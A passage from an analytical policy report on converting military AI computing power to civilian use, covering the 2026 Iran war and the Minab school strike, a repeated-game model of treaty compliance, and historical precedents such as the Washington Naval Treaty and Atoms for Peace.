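Smaller countries may see this differently. Bego (2026), in a paper on defence technology and the AI race for the think tank Chatham House, argues that defence money could help them catch up. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion from venture capitalists in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Governments can be reliable first customers for local companies, which then attract engineers and investors who also work on civilian products. Bego's examples include South Korea, which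 has drawn its large companies into military production, and Israel, which one index ranks seventh in AI although its economy is the 29th largest.

Bego also warns that AI companies and armed forces could come to depend on each other, which would increase distrust between countries and encourage them to build separate, incompatible systems. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, governments might feel pressure to support them for strategic reasons, so high spending could last longer than the market would justify. Bego calls these scenarios speculative and does not compare defence spending with the same amount of civilian support. The paper is therefore better evidence of why a government might want military AI than of whether it gets good value. A middle power that treats its defence budget as industrial policy would want another source of support for its AI companies before joining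 a reallocation agreement.

### Who would receive the chips

Chips released from military use could be far more useful to public researchers than to the companies that already own most AI chips, although those companies could put them to work fastest and would probably win an auction. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would have increased OpenAI's computing power by about 0.6 percent at the end of 2025, or roughly a day and a half of growth at that year's pace. Adding them to a national research service that had 1,000 would give it 11 times as much computing power as before, and researchers could attempt projects that had been impossible.

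Market prices hide this difference because they reflect what a buyer expects to earn. A scientist who shows that an old, unpatented drug treats a second disease may save thousands of lives and earn almost nothing. A company that improves its advertising by a fraction of a percent can earn millions, so it will outbid the scientist for the same chip.

Public researchers need staff, data and electricity as well as computing power. The medical teams in the COVID-19 consortium often needed expertise and patient records more than computing time. If a university would rather sell its donated chips and hire programmers, the government should have given it money instead. Money would probably suit hospitals better too, since most would find it easier to rent a working service than to run a data centre.

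Poorer countries have the least computing power, so each additional machine might help most there, and diplomats at the United Nations have long proposed passing military savings to them. The donor couldn't use its emergency laws to take back chips it had sent abroad, which should reassure a rival. But the recipient would need reliable power and trained staff, and the donor would worry about who else might rent the machines. In a Kroc Institute essay, Peter Quaranto suggests a cheaper cause to support, AI tools for preventing and ending wars, which civil society groups have begun to develop but can't afford to expand.

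Who receives the chips affects security as well as welfare. The big cloud companies sell computing to the Pentagon, so chips that went to them could return to military use under an ordinary contract. A rival would have good reason to insist that the chips go to universities or foreign hospitals, even if companies would use them more efficiently.

### The risks of more civilian AI

Civilian AI can also cause harm. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink distinguish between deliberate misuse, accidents and wider damage to society. As an example of political misuse, they cite a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing vote rigging, which spread just before Slovakia's 2023 election. They also warn that companies or researchers who openly release powerful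 general-purpose models could change how countries compete in military AI. If a state moved military resources into building such models, every army could use them for free.

Faster progress at the leading AI companies is a more direct risk. If the United States had given the five largest developers 600,000 H100-equivalents, about what the Pentagon's planned data centres might hold, they would have had around 10 percent more computing power at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, they would add that much in under a month. The speed-up would be modest, but it would work against an agreement meant to slow a dangerous race, and armed forces would probably use some of the resulting models.

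Negotiators could forbid recipients from training the most advanced models on transferred chips. That would work reasonably well for a university with no other large computers, but it would do little to restrain a company, which could run its medical research on the transferred chips and train advanced models on its own.

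## What a military AI advantage is worth and when rivals would both give it up

Moving military research to civilian aims would probably bring a country only a modest economic gain, so its government would decide mainly by how much military power it expected to lose. That loss also depends on what its rival can do with AI.

### What counts as an advantage

A claim about a military AI advantage should name the rival, the task and the length of the lead. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China, The Cipher Brief reported, but he did not specify the task. He was talking mostly about the models that companies build, and an army may need much longer than that to put a new model to use. A short lead is worth far more if a war starts during it.

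Some military uses of AI bring a gain in *absolute capability*, which helps an army whatever the enemy has. Software that plans supply convoys and saves a tenth of their fuel will save just as much if the other side buys it too. A gain in *relative position* exists only while the enemy lacks the same thing. If one headquarters needs ten minutes to respond to an attack and the other needs two hours, the faster one can attack again before its enemy has responded to the first attack. If both need ten minutes, neither has that advantage, and both have less time to notice a mistake.

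The advantage over a rival is the only benefit of military AI that disappears when both sides have it, so rivals could give it up together and lose little. An army that gave up its convoy software would burn more fuel even if its rival did the same. Negotiators should therefore find it easier to agree on slower decisions than on worse logistics. The same chips serve both purposes, so moving computing power to civilian use can't remove one without the other, though limiting how the chips are used could, at least in principle.

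### The war on Iran

The best recent evidence of what AI adds comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, using Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and propose targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, collects what the commanders have said about it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said threat intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. These would be very large gains, but the claims come from the people who run the operations.

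The war has gone much less well than one would expect from those numbers. Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in under forty days. But O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nine months on, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

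The pace of the strikes supports the same conclusion. It fell from 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 320 a day over the next 37. Commanders usually put the most effort into the opening attack, so some decline was to be expected. But it could also reflect a shortage of worthwhile targets or munitions, and AI can't do much about either. The Senate Appropriations Committee concluded that operations in 2026 had exposed thin American munitions stocks and the limits of the country's defence industry.

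Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, draws the opposite lesson. He agrees that the United States lost in Iran, but blames its military's reliance on expensive crewed ships and aircraft and its lack of large numbers of AI-guided drones. His model is Ukraine, which he says makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and uses AI to find targets almost in real time. He says drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Ferguson invests in AI companies, and his claim that a large drone force would have changed the result is a guess. But he may well be right that AI counts for more when an army has enough cheap weapons to use its output.

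Nuclear weapons aside, he also lists four things that will determine military power: the capacity to make drones, AI and its infrastructure, data from real fighting, and the political ability to use all of these well. Data centres are only part of one item on that list. A state that handed over half its military compute could keep its drone factories, its battlefield data and its experienced officers.

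Iran is also a poor guide to a war between the United States and China. It had nothing comparable to Maven, so the American forces had their full relative advantage and still did not win a settled victory. Against an opponent with a similar system, the gain from deciding faster would be smaller and might disappear.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 156 to 182, most of them children. According to The Intercept (2026), a preliminary US inquiry found that US forces had made a "targeting error" using long-outdated coordinates. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

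The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American database still listed it as such. Satellite images showed separating walls by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system from the database that planners used for targeting. Some Central Command staff apparently trusted Maven to catch outdated information like this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

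The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a slightly different account from CNN's sources, who said the Pentagon's platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-check old intelligence and that staff ignored the prompts to save time. So it is unclear whether people trusted the software too much or paid it too little attention. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

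An army without AI could have made the same mistake. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. AI probably quickened the pace in Minab, which left people less time to find an error that had been in a database for years. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies what armies already do.

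There isn't much evidence that AI has made targeting safer, either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. The military has not disclosed which strikes used the software, so Shabibi can't show that it caused harm.

Mistakes like the one in Minab give armed forces a reason to slow their targeting. But an army that slows down alone gives its rival the advantage, so it would want the rival to slow down too.

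### Plans for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is betting that AI will matter more in the next war. It asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year, The Cipher Brief reported. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a $53.6 billion request for drones and related systems, which includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy", which presumably means software that lets drones work together.

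Much of the money may never arrive. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that roughly $50 billion of it depends on the same stalled $350 billion package as the AI Arsenal. Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027. A memo of 3 December set milestones for the command, but support for it in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

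If the plan does go ahead, it will put a lot of military AI beyond the reach of a reallocation agreement. Ferguson expects cheaper chips to put AI inside every drone, partly because a drone that makes its own decisions doesn't need a radio link that the enemy can jam. Those chips are poorly suited to conversion, and the drones would still work after a state transferred its data centres. If only AI can react quickly enough to an attack by thousands of drones, as Ferguson argues, no state will want to give up its AI defences while it suspects that a rival still has the drones.

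### Why rivals arm even when neither wants to

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival less safe, so both arm. The planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, is an example. Michael told the Senate that its interceptors in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Americans see this as protection, but a Chinese planner has to consider that the United States could attack first and rely on the shield to stop whatever missiles China had left. China could respond by building more missiles, and the United States would then need a bigger shield.

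AI makes the problem worse because it has low *distinguishability*, meaning that outsiders can't easily tell its military use from its civilian use, or defence from attack. A model that recognises incoming drones can also help to guide outgoing ones. A state would have less to fear if it could see that its rival's plans were purely defensive.

Analysts disagree about whether a slower race would help. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety,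 and because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may strike first. An agreement that slowed military AI without making it more visible would not reduce the danger that worries Kreps, and could prolong it.

The *commitment problem* is a state's inability to bind itself to keep a promise that it would later gain by breaking. More information would not solve it. Even if China knew for certain that the present American government meant no harm, it would still have to worry about a later government with much stronger AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) divide this worry into two problems. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that would deter a state today may look trivial to it once it is far more powerful. The *type shift problem* is that a country's leaders and their aims can change, so good intentions now prove little about intentions later. Both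 can tempt a weaker state to attack before the gap widens.

Reallocation would face the power shift problem almost immediately, because the civilian compute each state could use for breakout would keep growing. So states might well be more tempted to cheat in the agreement's fifth year than in its first.

### A repeated game of conversion

A simple game shows when two states, A and B, could still honor an agreement to convert their military compute to civilian use. Every quarter, each state either converts its compute or secretly keeps it for military use. The payoffs are invented numbers for how well the quarter turns out for each state, with A's first.

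| | B converts | B secretly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A converts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A secretly keeps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, A does better by keeping its compute, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B converts, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both keep their compute and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both converted.

Playing every quarter changes this, because a cheater can lose future payoffs. Suppose that it takes *k* quarters for the other state to discover the cheating, and that both then go back to rivalry for good. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to the next quarter compared with this one. A state that keeps its promise gets 3 every quarter, and a cheater gets 5 for *k* quarters and then 1 for ever:

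value of converting = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

value of cheating = [5 × (1 − d^k) + 1 × d^k] ÷ (1 − d)

Converting is at least as good as cheating when:

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a cheater gains each quarter before discovery, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from successful cheating and open rivalry. The threat to return to rivalry is believable because once B keeps its compute for military use, A would only hurt itself by converting its own to civilian use.

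With *d* at 0.9, the agreement holds if detection takes at most six quarters, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. If secret military compute were worth more, so that a lone cheater got 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to (9 − 3) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.75, and the agreement would hold only if detection took at most two quarters.

The result is very sensitive to *d*, the weight a government puts on next quarter's payoffs. At 0.9 a quarter, a payoff one year away counts for about two thirds as much as the same payoff today, which makes the government quite impatient. The weight also reflects the chance that there will be no next quarter, so it is low for a government that expects to lose office or fight a war soon.

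| Weight on the next quarter (*d*) | Longest delay if cheating pays 5 | Longest delay if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |
| 0.90 | 6 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 0.95 | 13 quarters | 5 quarters |
| 0.98 | 34 quarters | 14 quarters |

Patient governments that expect peace could accept very slow inspections. If a crisis over Taiwan made both sides expect a war within the year, the same inspections might no longer be good enough.

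### What the game leaves out

The most serious omission is that a cheater may keep what it gained, which is the form the power shift problem takes in this game. In the game, both sides' payoffs return to 1 once the cheating is discovered, as if the secret programme had achieved nothing lasting. Suppose instead that the cheater's head start leaves it with 2 a quarter from then on. The threshold becomes (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2), or about 0.67, and with *d* at 0.9 the longest tolerable delay falls from six quarters to three. If the head start is worth 3 a quarter, no inspection is fast enough, because a cheater would do as well after being caught as it would have by keeping its word.

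Payoffs can also change during the agreement. If the reward for cheating rose from 5 to 9 as AI improved, inspections that took a year would be fast enough at first but too slow later.

False alarms could also end an agreement. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating in one quarter out of twenty, an agreement with permanent punishment would last only five years on average, even between two honest states. Real governments would probably start with a warning or a short suspension, which would forgive honest mistakes but also weaken the deterrent against cheating.

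A state's decisions are also made by different people, who can change. A defence ministry might cheat without telling the diplomats, and an election can replace a patient government with an impatient one. Third countries matter too. Ferguson thinks neither the United States nor China would accept limits on the most advanced AI while Russia, India, Israel and several private companies pursued it. Finally, a state that cheated by keeping a tenth of its compute would gain less than one that kept all of it, but would be much harder to catch.

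### Leaders and followers

The game also treats A and B as equals. If A is so far ahead that open rivalry already gives it 3 a quarter, it has no reason to sign, because converting would gain it nothing and it could still do better by cheating. A state that is behind gets less from rivalry and has more reason to welcome limits, because they would hold the leader back.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make this case against China. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control. They charge that China wants international limits on AI for two reasons: it intends to cheat while American law makes American companies comply, and it is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone would help it catch up. They also think that inspections can't work, because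 the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. They would prefer the United States to deny China chips, tools and talent without negotiating. (The section with the argument about inspections is one that they say Claude largely wrote.)

China's two supposed motives don't fit together very well. If a limit holds the leader back, a follower caught cheating loses that benefit, so it has some reason to comply for as long as the limit is useful. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China would cheat comes from trade agreements, while their examples of broken arms treaties are German and Soviet. This evidence supports insisting on good inspections, but it doesn't show that every agreement would favour China. Their own alternative is also hard to enforce, since they describe restricted chips reaching China through fraud and Chinese customers renting them in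 the cloud.

Some of the other essays that Kreps and colleagues collected answer the same argument, although they predate Dodge and Hochberg's work. Brundage thinks inspectors could check compliance for the most advanced systems, partly by accounting for how large stocks of chips have been used, but not for the many smaller systems.

James Fearon, a political scientist, questions how much being first to AGI is worth. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attempt that it could never rehearse. The enemy could respond with decoys, by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or by smuggling small weapons into the attacker's country in advance. So Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the leader would give up less by accepting limits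 than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. But his argument is weaker for places that have no nuclear weapons. In a war over Taiwan, a lead in AI might matter a great deal without anyone needing to destroy China's nuclear weapons.

It isn't obvious whether the United States or China is the leader. The United States has the best models and far more compute. But Ferguson thinks that China's AI industry is approaching parity, and that China makes far more drones and leads in the software that controls swarms of them. China has not fought a war since 1979, however, so it lacks battlefield data. Each country could reasonably think it is behind in something, which leaves room for a trade, such as American compute for Chinese drones, though negotiators would struggle to agree on how much of one to exchange for the other.

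Equal cuts in military-owned computers would not produce parity, because American forces could fall back on more civilian compute than their rivals. American officials who reject parity might therefore accept such an agreement.

### How a powerful state might reassure others

A leader that won't accept equality could still try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse its lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could do this if AI gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the lasting ability to get its way in everything. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but they think fear of one could lead a rival to start a war early, so reassurance could make the United States safer too.

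Public promises are so easy to make that rivals have little reason to believe them. Patell and Guest compare several kinds of *costly signal*, actions that require enough sacrifice to be informative. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between two of them. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that an early war would mean a loss of 30 for either.

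- A *sunk cost* is one that the government pays now, whatever it does later. If it pays 20 to look peaceful, a restrained government ends up with −20, which is better than a war. An aggressive one pays the same 20, waits, and ends up with 80. Both would pay, so the rival learns nothing.
- *Tying hands* means setting up a penalty that the government pays only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty of 120, domination would leave even an aggressive government with −20, so it holds back.

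In the basic model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant state would have little to fear from other governments.

Giving military chips to hospitals looks like a sunk cost. A government that planned to dominate its rivals might be willing to make the transfer, especially if the agreement did not limit its future purchases.

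Patell and Guest think that *reducible costs*, which a state incurs at once but can recover by behaving well, are more promising. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. It is hard to know how many chips would be enough, since a stock that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with very powerful AI. Such a country might also take the chips back by force. Still, the idea suits reallocation quite well, because civilian researchers could use the chips every day and an aggressive government would have no end date to wait for.

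More radically, a state could try to make domination impossible, for instance with weapons that can fire only after an attack. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. They concede that rivals would find it extremely hard to confirm that the state had no other, unrestricted weapons or AI systems.

Patell and Guest suggest smaller steps for the near term. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. They don't expect any one of these steps to be enough, but they think several together might reassure a rival that is unsure what the United States can do or intends to do. Reassurance would be much harder if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to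 use it.

The paper came out on 23 February 2026. Five days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. China has nuclear weapons and is in a very different position from Iran, but its officials are probably less willing now to accept an American promise to respect sovereignty.

Patell and Guest mostly consider what the United States could do alone and leave agreements between several countries to later research. A mutual arrangement might work better because each state could hold some of the other's chips.

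### When both would agree

The table shows how much each favourable condition would help in the game. It changes one payoff at a time, with *d* held at 0.9, and gives the longest detection delay at which the agreement could still hold.

| Condition | Change in the payoffs | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | None | 6 quarters |
| Rivalry costs so much that ending it saves more | Converting together is worth 4, not 3 | 13 quarters |
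| Rivalry puts both states in danger | Rivalry is worth −2, not 1 | 11 quarters |
| The compute has little value in battle | A lone cheater gets 3.5, not 5 | 15 quarters |
| One state is far ahead | Rivalry is worth 3 to the leader, not 1 | No delay is short enough |

An agreement depends most on rough parity, unless the leader gets something else in return. The United States and China may be close enough for one. The American lead of six to twelve months in AI models is not very large, but American officials say they want to extend it, and a government that expects to pull further ahead will act as if it already has.

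Military rivalry is expensive in autonomous weapons but less so in computing power, which armed forces can rent from companies that would build data centres anyway. A state would therefore save relatively little by giving up its military computing power.

Even sceptics of arms control accept that the two governments could work together against some shared dangers. Ferguson expects no broad agreement but thinks they might cooperate to stop AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. Fearon also sees a common interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists, though he expects it to be very hard to act on. But converting data centres to civilian use would do little about either danger. Rules reserving certain decisions for humans would address accidental war more directly, and the two presidents reportedly already agree on the principle.

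Of these conditions, battlefield value is the one the two governments are most likely to misjudge. The war on Iran gives some reason to think that faster targeting is worth less than its supporters believe. But Pentagon officials have drawn the opposite conclusion and asked for far more money, and a government will bargain according to what it believes. Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that stability with AGI depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, even if they are wrong.

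Detection may be the hardest condition to meet. The game assumes that inspectors eventually find what a cheater hides. But inspectors who watched only the converted machines would miss a state secretly renting others, so cheating could last much longer than six quarters.

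## Agreements that moved weapons, materials or budgets to civilian use

Rival states have never agreed to hand military computers to civilians, but they have signed or proposed similar agreements for warships, uranium, budgets and chemical plants. The two agreements that moved the most into civilian use covered weapons material and factories that their owners no longer wanted.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

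After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships that their voters did not want to pay for. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

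| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The United States had to give up 15 old battleships and 13 unfinished capital ships, according to the treaty's table in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand. A navy had six months to make each ship useless for war, mainly by removing its guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, and eighteen months to sink it or break it up. The treaty created no inspectorate, but the five governments told each other about the ships they were replacing, and a battleship takes years to build in a yard that foreigners can watch. Tonnage is a complicated measurement, as Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, notes, so the negotiators agreed on a common one, the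 weight of a fully equipped ship without its fuel. Negotiators on AI would need a similar convention for comparing chips, such as the H100-equivalent.

The only direct civilian product of the Washington Naval Treaty was scrap metal. The one kind of conversion it allowed turned warships into other warships. To save money, each navy could rebuild two hulls that were due to be scrapped as aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the limit for other carriers was 27,000. The United States rebuilt *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan rebuilt *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) argue in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, that the treaty did a lot to encourage carriers, because the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances and barely touched their carrier ones.

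Navies also began competing in cruisers, which were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but not in number. In 1927 the governments met in Geneva to deal with the growing numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy stayed away and the others could not agree on shares. They agreed on limits in London in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew them, and by the mid-1930s the system was collapsing. A cap on military data centres would probably shift spending in the same way, towards drones that carry their own chips.

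The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred its five signatories from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches. An agreement on compute might need a similar rule for commercial data centres, perhaps a limit on how much capacity the armed forces can reserve there in advance.

### Atoms for Peace

In his speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower asked for more than a reduction in atomic material for military purposes. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material (which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity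 for regions short of power. The proposal eventually led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to an account in the IAEA's bulletin, Admiral Lewis Strauss suggested storing the uranium diluted and in solution to prevent theft.

Eisenhower thought the first deposits would be small, and saw a great advantage in starting without a worldwide system of inspection. The agency would only have to weigh what it received. But nothing in the plan would have stopped a government from making more weapons material. If a state produced 50 tonnes a year and deposited one, its stockpile would still grow by 49 tonnes a year. Deposits also suited the United States, which had far more material than the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that month that the country could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

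The bank never worked as Eisenhower had described it. At the 1956 conference on the new agency's statute, he still called for joint contributions from materials "stockpiled for war" (Eisenhower 1956, *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*). When the agency opened in 1957, the United States offered it about 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs and reactors use, while the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. Few countries asked for any of it. The United States had already set aside 20,000 kilograms for peaceful use abroad, according to a document in a nuclear archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Countries could get reactors and fuel directly from the United States, which kept more influence that way. Uranium was also much more plentiful than governments had expected, so nobody needed a bank to ration it.

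The International Atomic Energy Agency kept its other two jobs, which were to promote nuclear technology and to check that countries did not divert its help to weapons. The second job grew much larger after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, because the treaty required states without nuclear weapons, but not those with them, to accept the agency's inspections. Inspectors therefore spent most of their time in countries that had no weapons material to deposit. The agency finally opened a uranium bank in Kazakhstan in 2017, but it bought the reactor fuel on the market with donated money.

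Civilian nuclear aid also taught people skills they could use to make weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. American laboratories also trained Indian scientists. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had warned his American counterpart in 1954 that civilian reactors would spread weapons material around the world.

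Those countries might have learned the same skills without American help, but later. Similarly, a foreign laboratory that learned to train large models on donated chips could then train military models.

### What recent authors take from it for AI

Several writers have proposed a similar bargain for AI, including Patrick Roberts in *AI for Peace* (2019) and Cullen O'Keefe in *Chips for Peace* (2024). O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that adopt safety rules. His plan is closer to what happened after 1953 than to what Eisenhower proposed, because the leading states would offer civilian technology to other countries without giving up any military stock.

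Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author think the bargain fits AI badly. AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, so it is hard to say which uses a country must give up in return for help. Competition also makes it hard for a leading state to promise credibly that it will put safety first. They warn that limiting who can buy advanced chips could deepen geopolitical divisions and even provoke an arms race. They prefer "if-then commitments", under which developers can continue until tests find a dangerous capability agreed on beforehand. These would limit what companies build but wouldn't move military resources to civilian use.

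In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 specialists to compare AI with nuclear technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), its report on the meeting, calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants doubted that an agency like the IAEA would suit AI, mainly because private companies lead AI development. They favoured gradual steps such as building norms and confidence between governments.

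Private ownership is probably the biggest difference between reallocating computing power today and reallocating fissionable material in 1953. The American government then owned all the fissionable material in the country by law, and its monopoly lasted until August 1964, according to another document in the archive of ICAAD. Eisenhower could therefore offer part of the national stockpile. A president today could offer only the few percent of American computing power that the armed forces own or plan to buy. Offering the rest would require a new law or the cooperation of the companies that own it.

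### The parallel cuts of 1964

Governments can also cut military work in parallel, without a treaty. In early 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, hoping that other states would follow. On 20 April he announced a further reduction. Together, the cuts would lower plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent over four years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a statement in Moscow the same day.

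The Soviet side of the exchange was much vaguer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium. He said he would decide that based on the total production of all the NATO countries, and that he knew nothing about France's plans. He wrote that "This is not a disarmament measure," but he liked the method of "mutual example" and suggested trying it on the troops that each side kept in Germany.

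Realtime1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*, an account written as if on the day, reports that the cuts came with no provision for inspection and that their effect on total Soviet output was unknown. The lack of inspection probably didn't matter much to Johnson, because the United States was making more material than it could use, a surplus he described as "unneeded". A state can easily give up a surplus without inspectors, since it loses little if its rival cheats.

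Johnson offered to close more plants "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides", but no such agreement followed. *We can't go on the way we are* (National Security Archive, 2010) documents repeated American attempts, beginning under Eisenhower, to negotiate a worldwide end to the production of weapons material, but there is still no such treaty. The Soviet stock of warheads grew from around 5,000 in 1964 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

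Some of the American plants did switch to civilian work. The law that ended the government's monopoly let private companies own nuclear fuel, and the enrichment plants increasingly supplied power stations. One in Kentucky was still doing so in the 2000s.

### The 10 percent resolution of 1973

In 1973 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 3093 A, a Soviet proposal that called on the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by 10 percent and give part of the savings to developing countries (United Nations, *Reduction of military budgets*, 1988). But the resolution was only a recommendation, and none of the five made the reduction.

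Britain did not support the resolution, for a reason that still applies. In a written answer (Hansard, 1977), a Foreign Office minister told MPs that states calculate their military budgets on different bases and some publish too little information. The Soviet Union was the obvious example. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev admitted that it was spending 77.3 billion roubles a year on defence, nearly four times the 20.2 billion in its published budget. A 10 percent cut to the published figure would have saved 2 billion roubles, less than 3 percent of actual spending. The government could also have met the target without saving anything, by moving 2 billion roubles of weapons research to a civilian ministry.

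Soviet prices, which bore little relation to costs, would have distorted the comparison even if both budgets had been honest.

The Assembly responded by asking for expert studies. In November 1974 its disarmament committee approved a follow-up resolution that drew on the first study, by 89 votes to 2 with 13 abstentions, according to a UN General Assembly report. In 1980 the UN introduced a standard form for governments to report their military spending. Reporting is voluntary, however, and the form provides no way to detect spending that a government leaves out.

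A 10 percent cut in military AI budgets would have the same problem, because China publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's detailed budget request. A budget cut could perhaps supplement an agreement that counted something physical.

### Weapons uranium as power-station fuel

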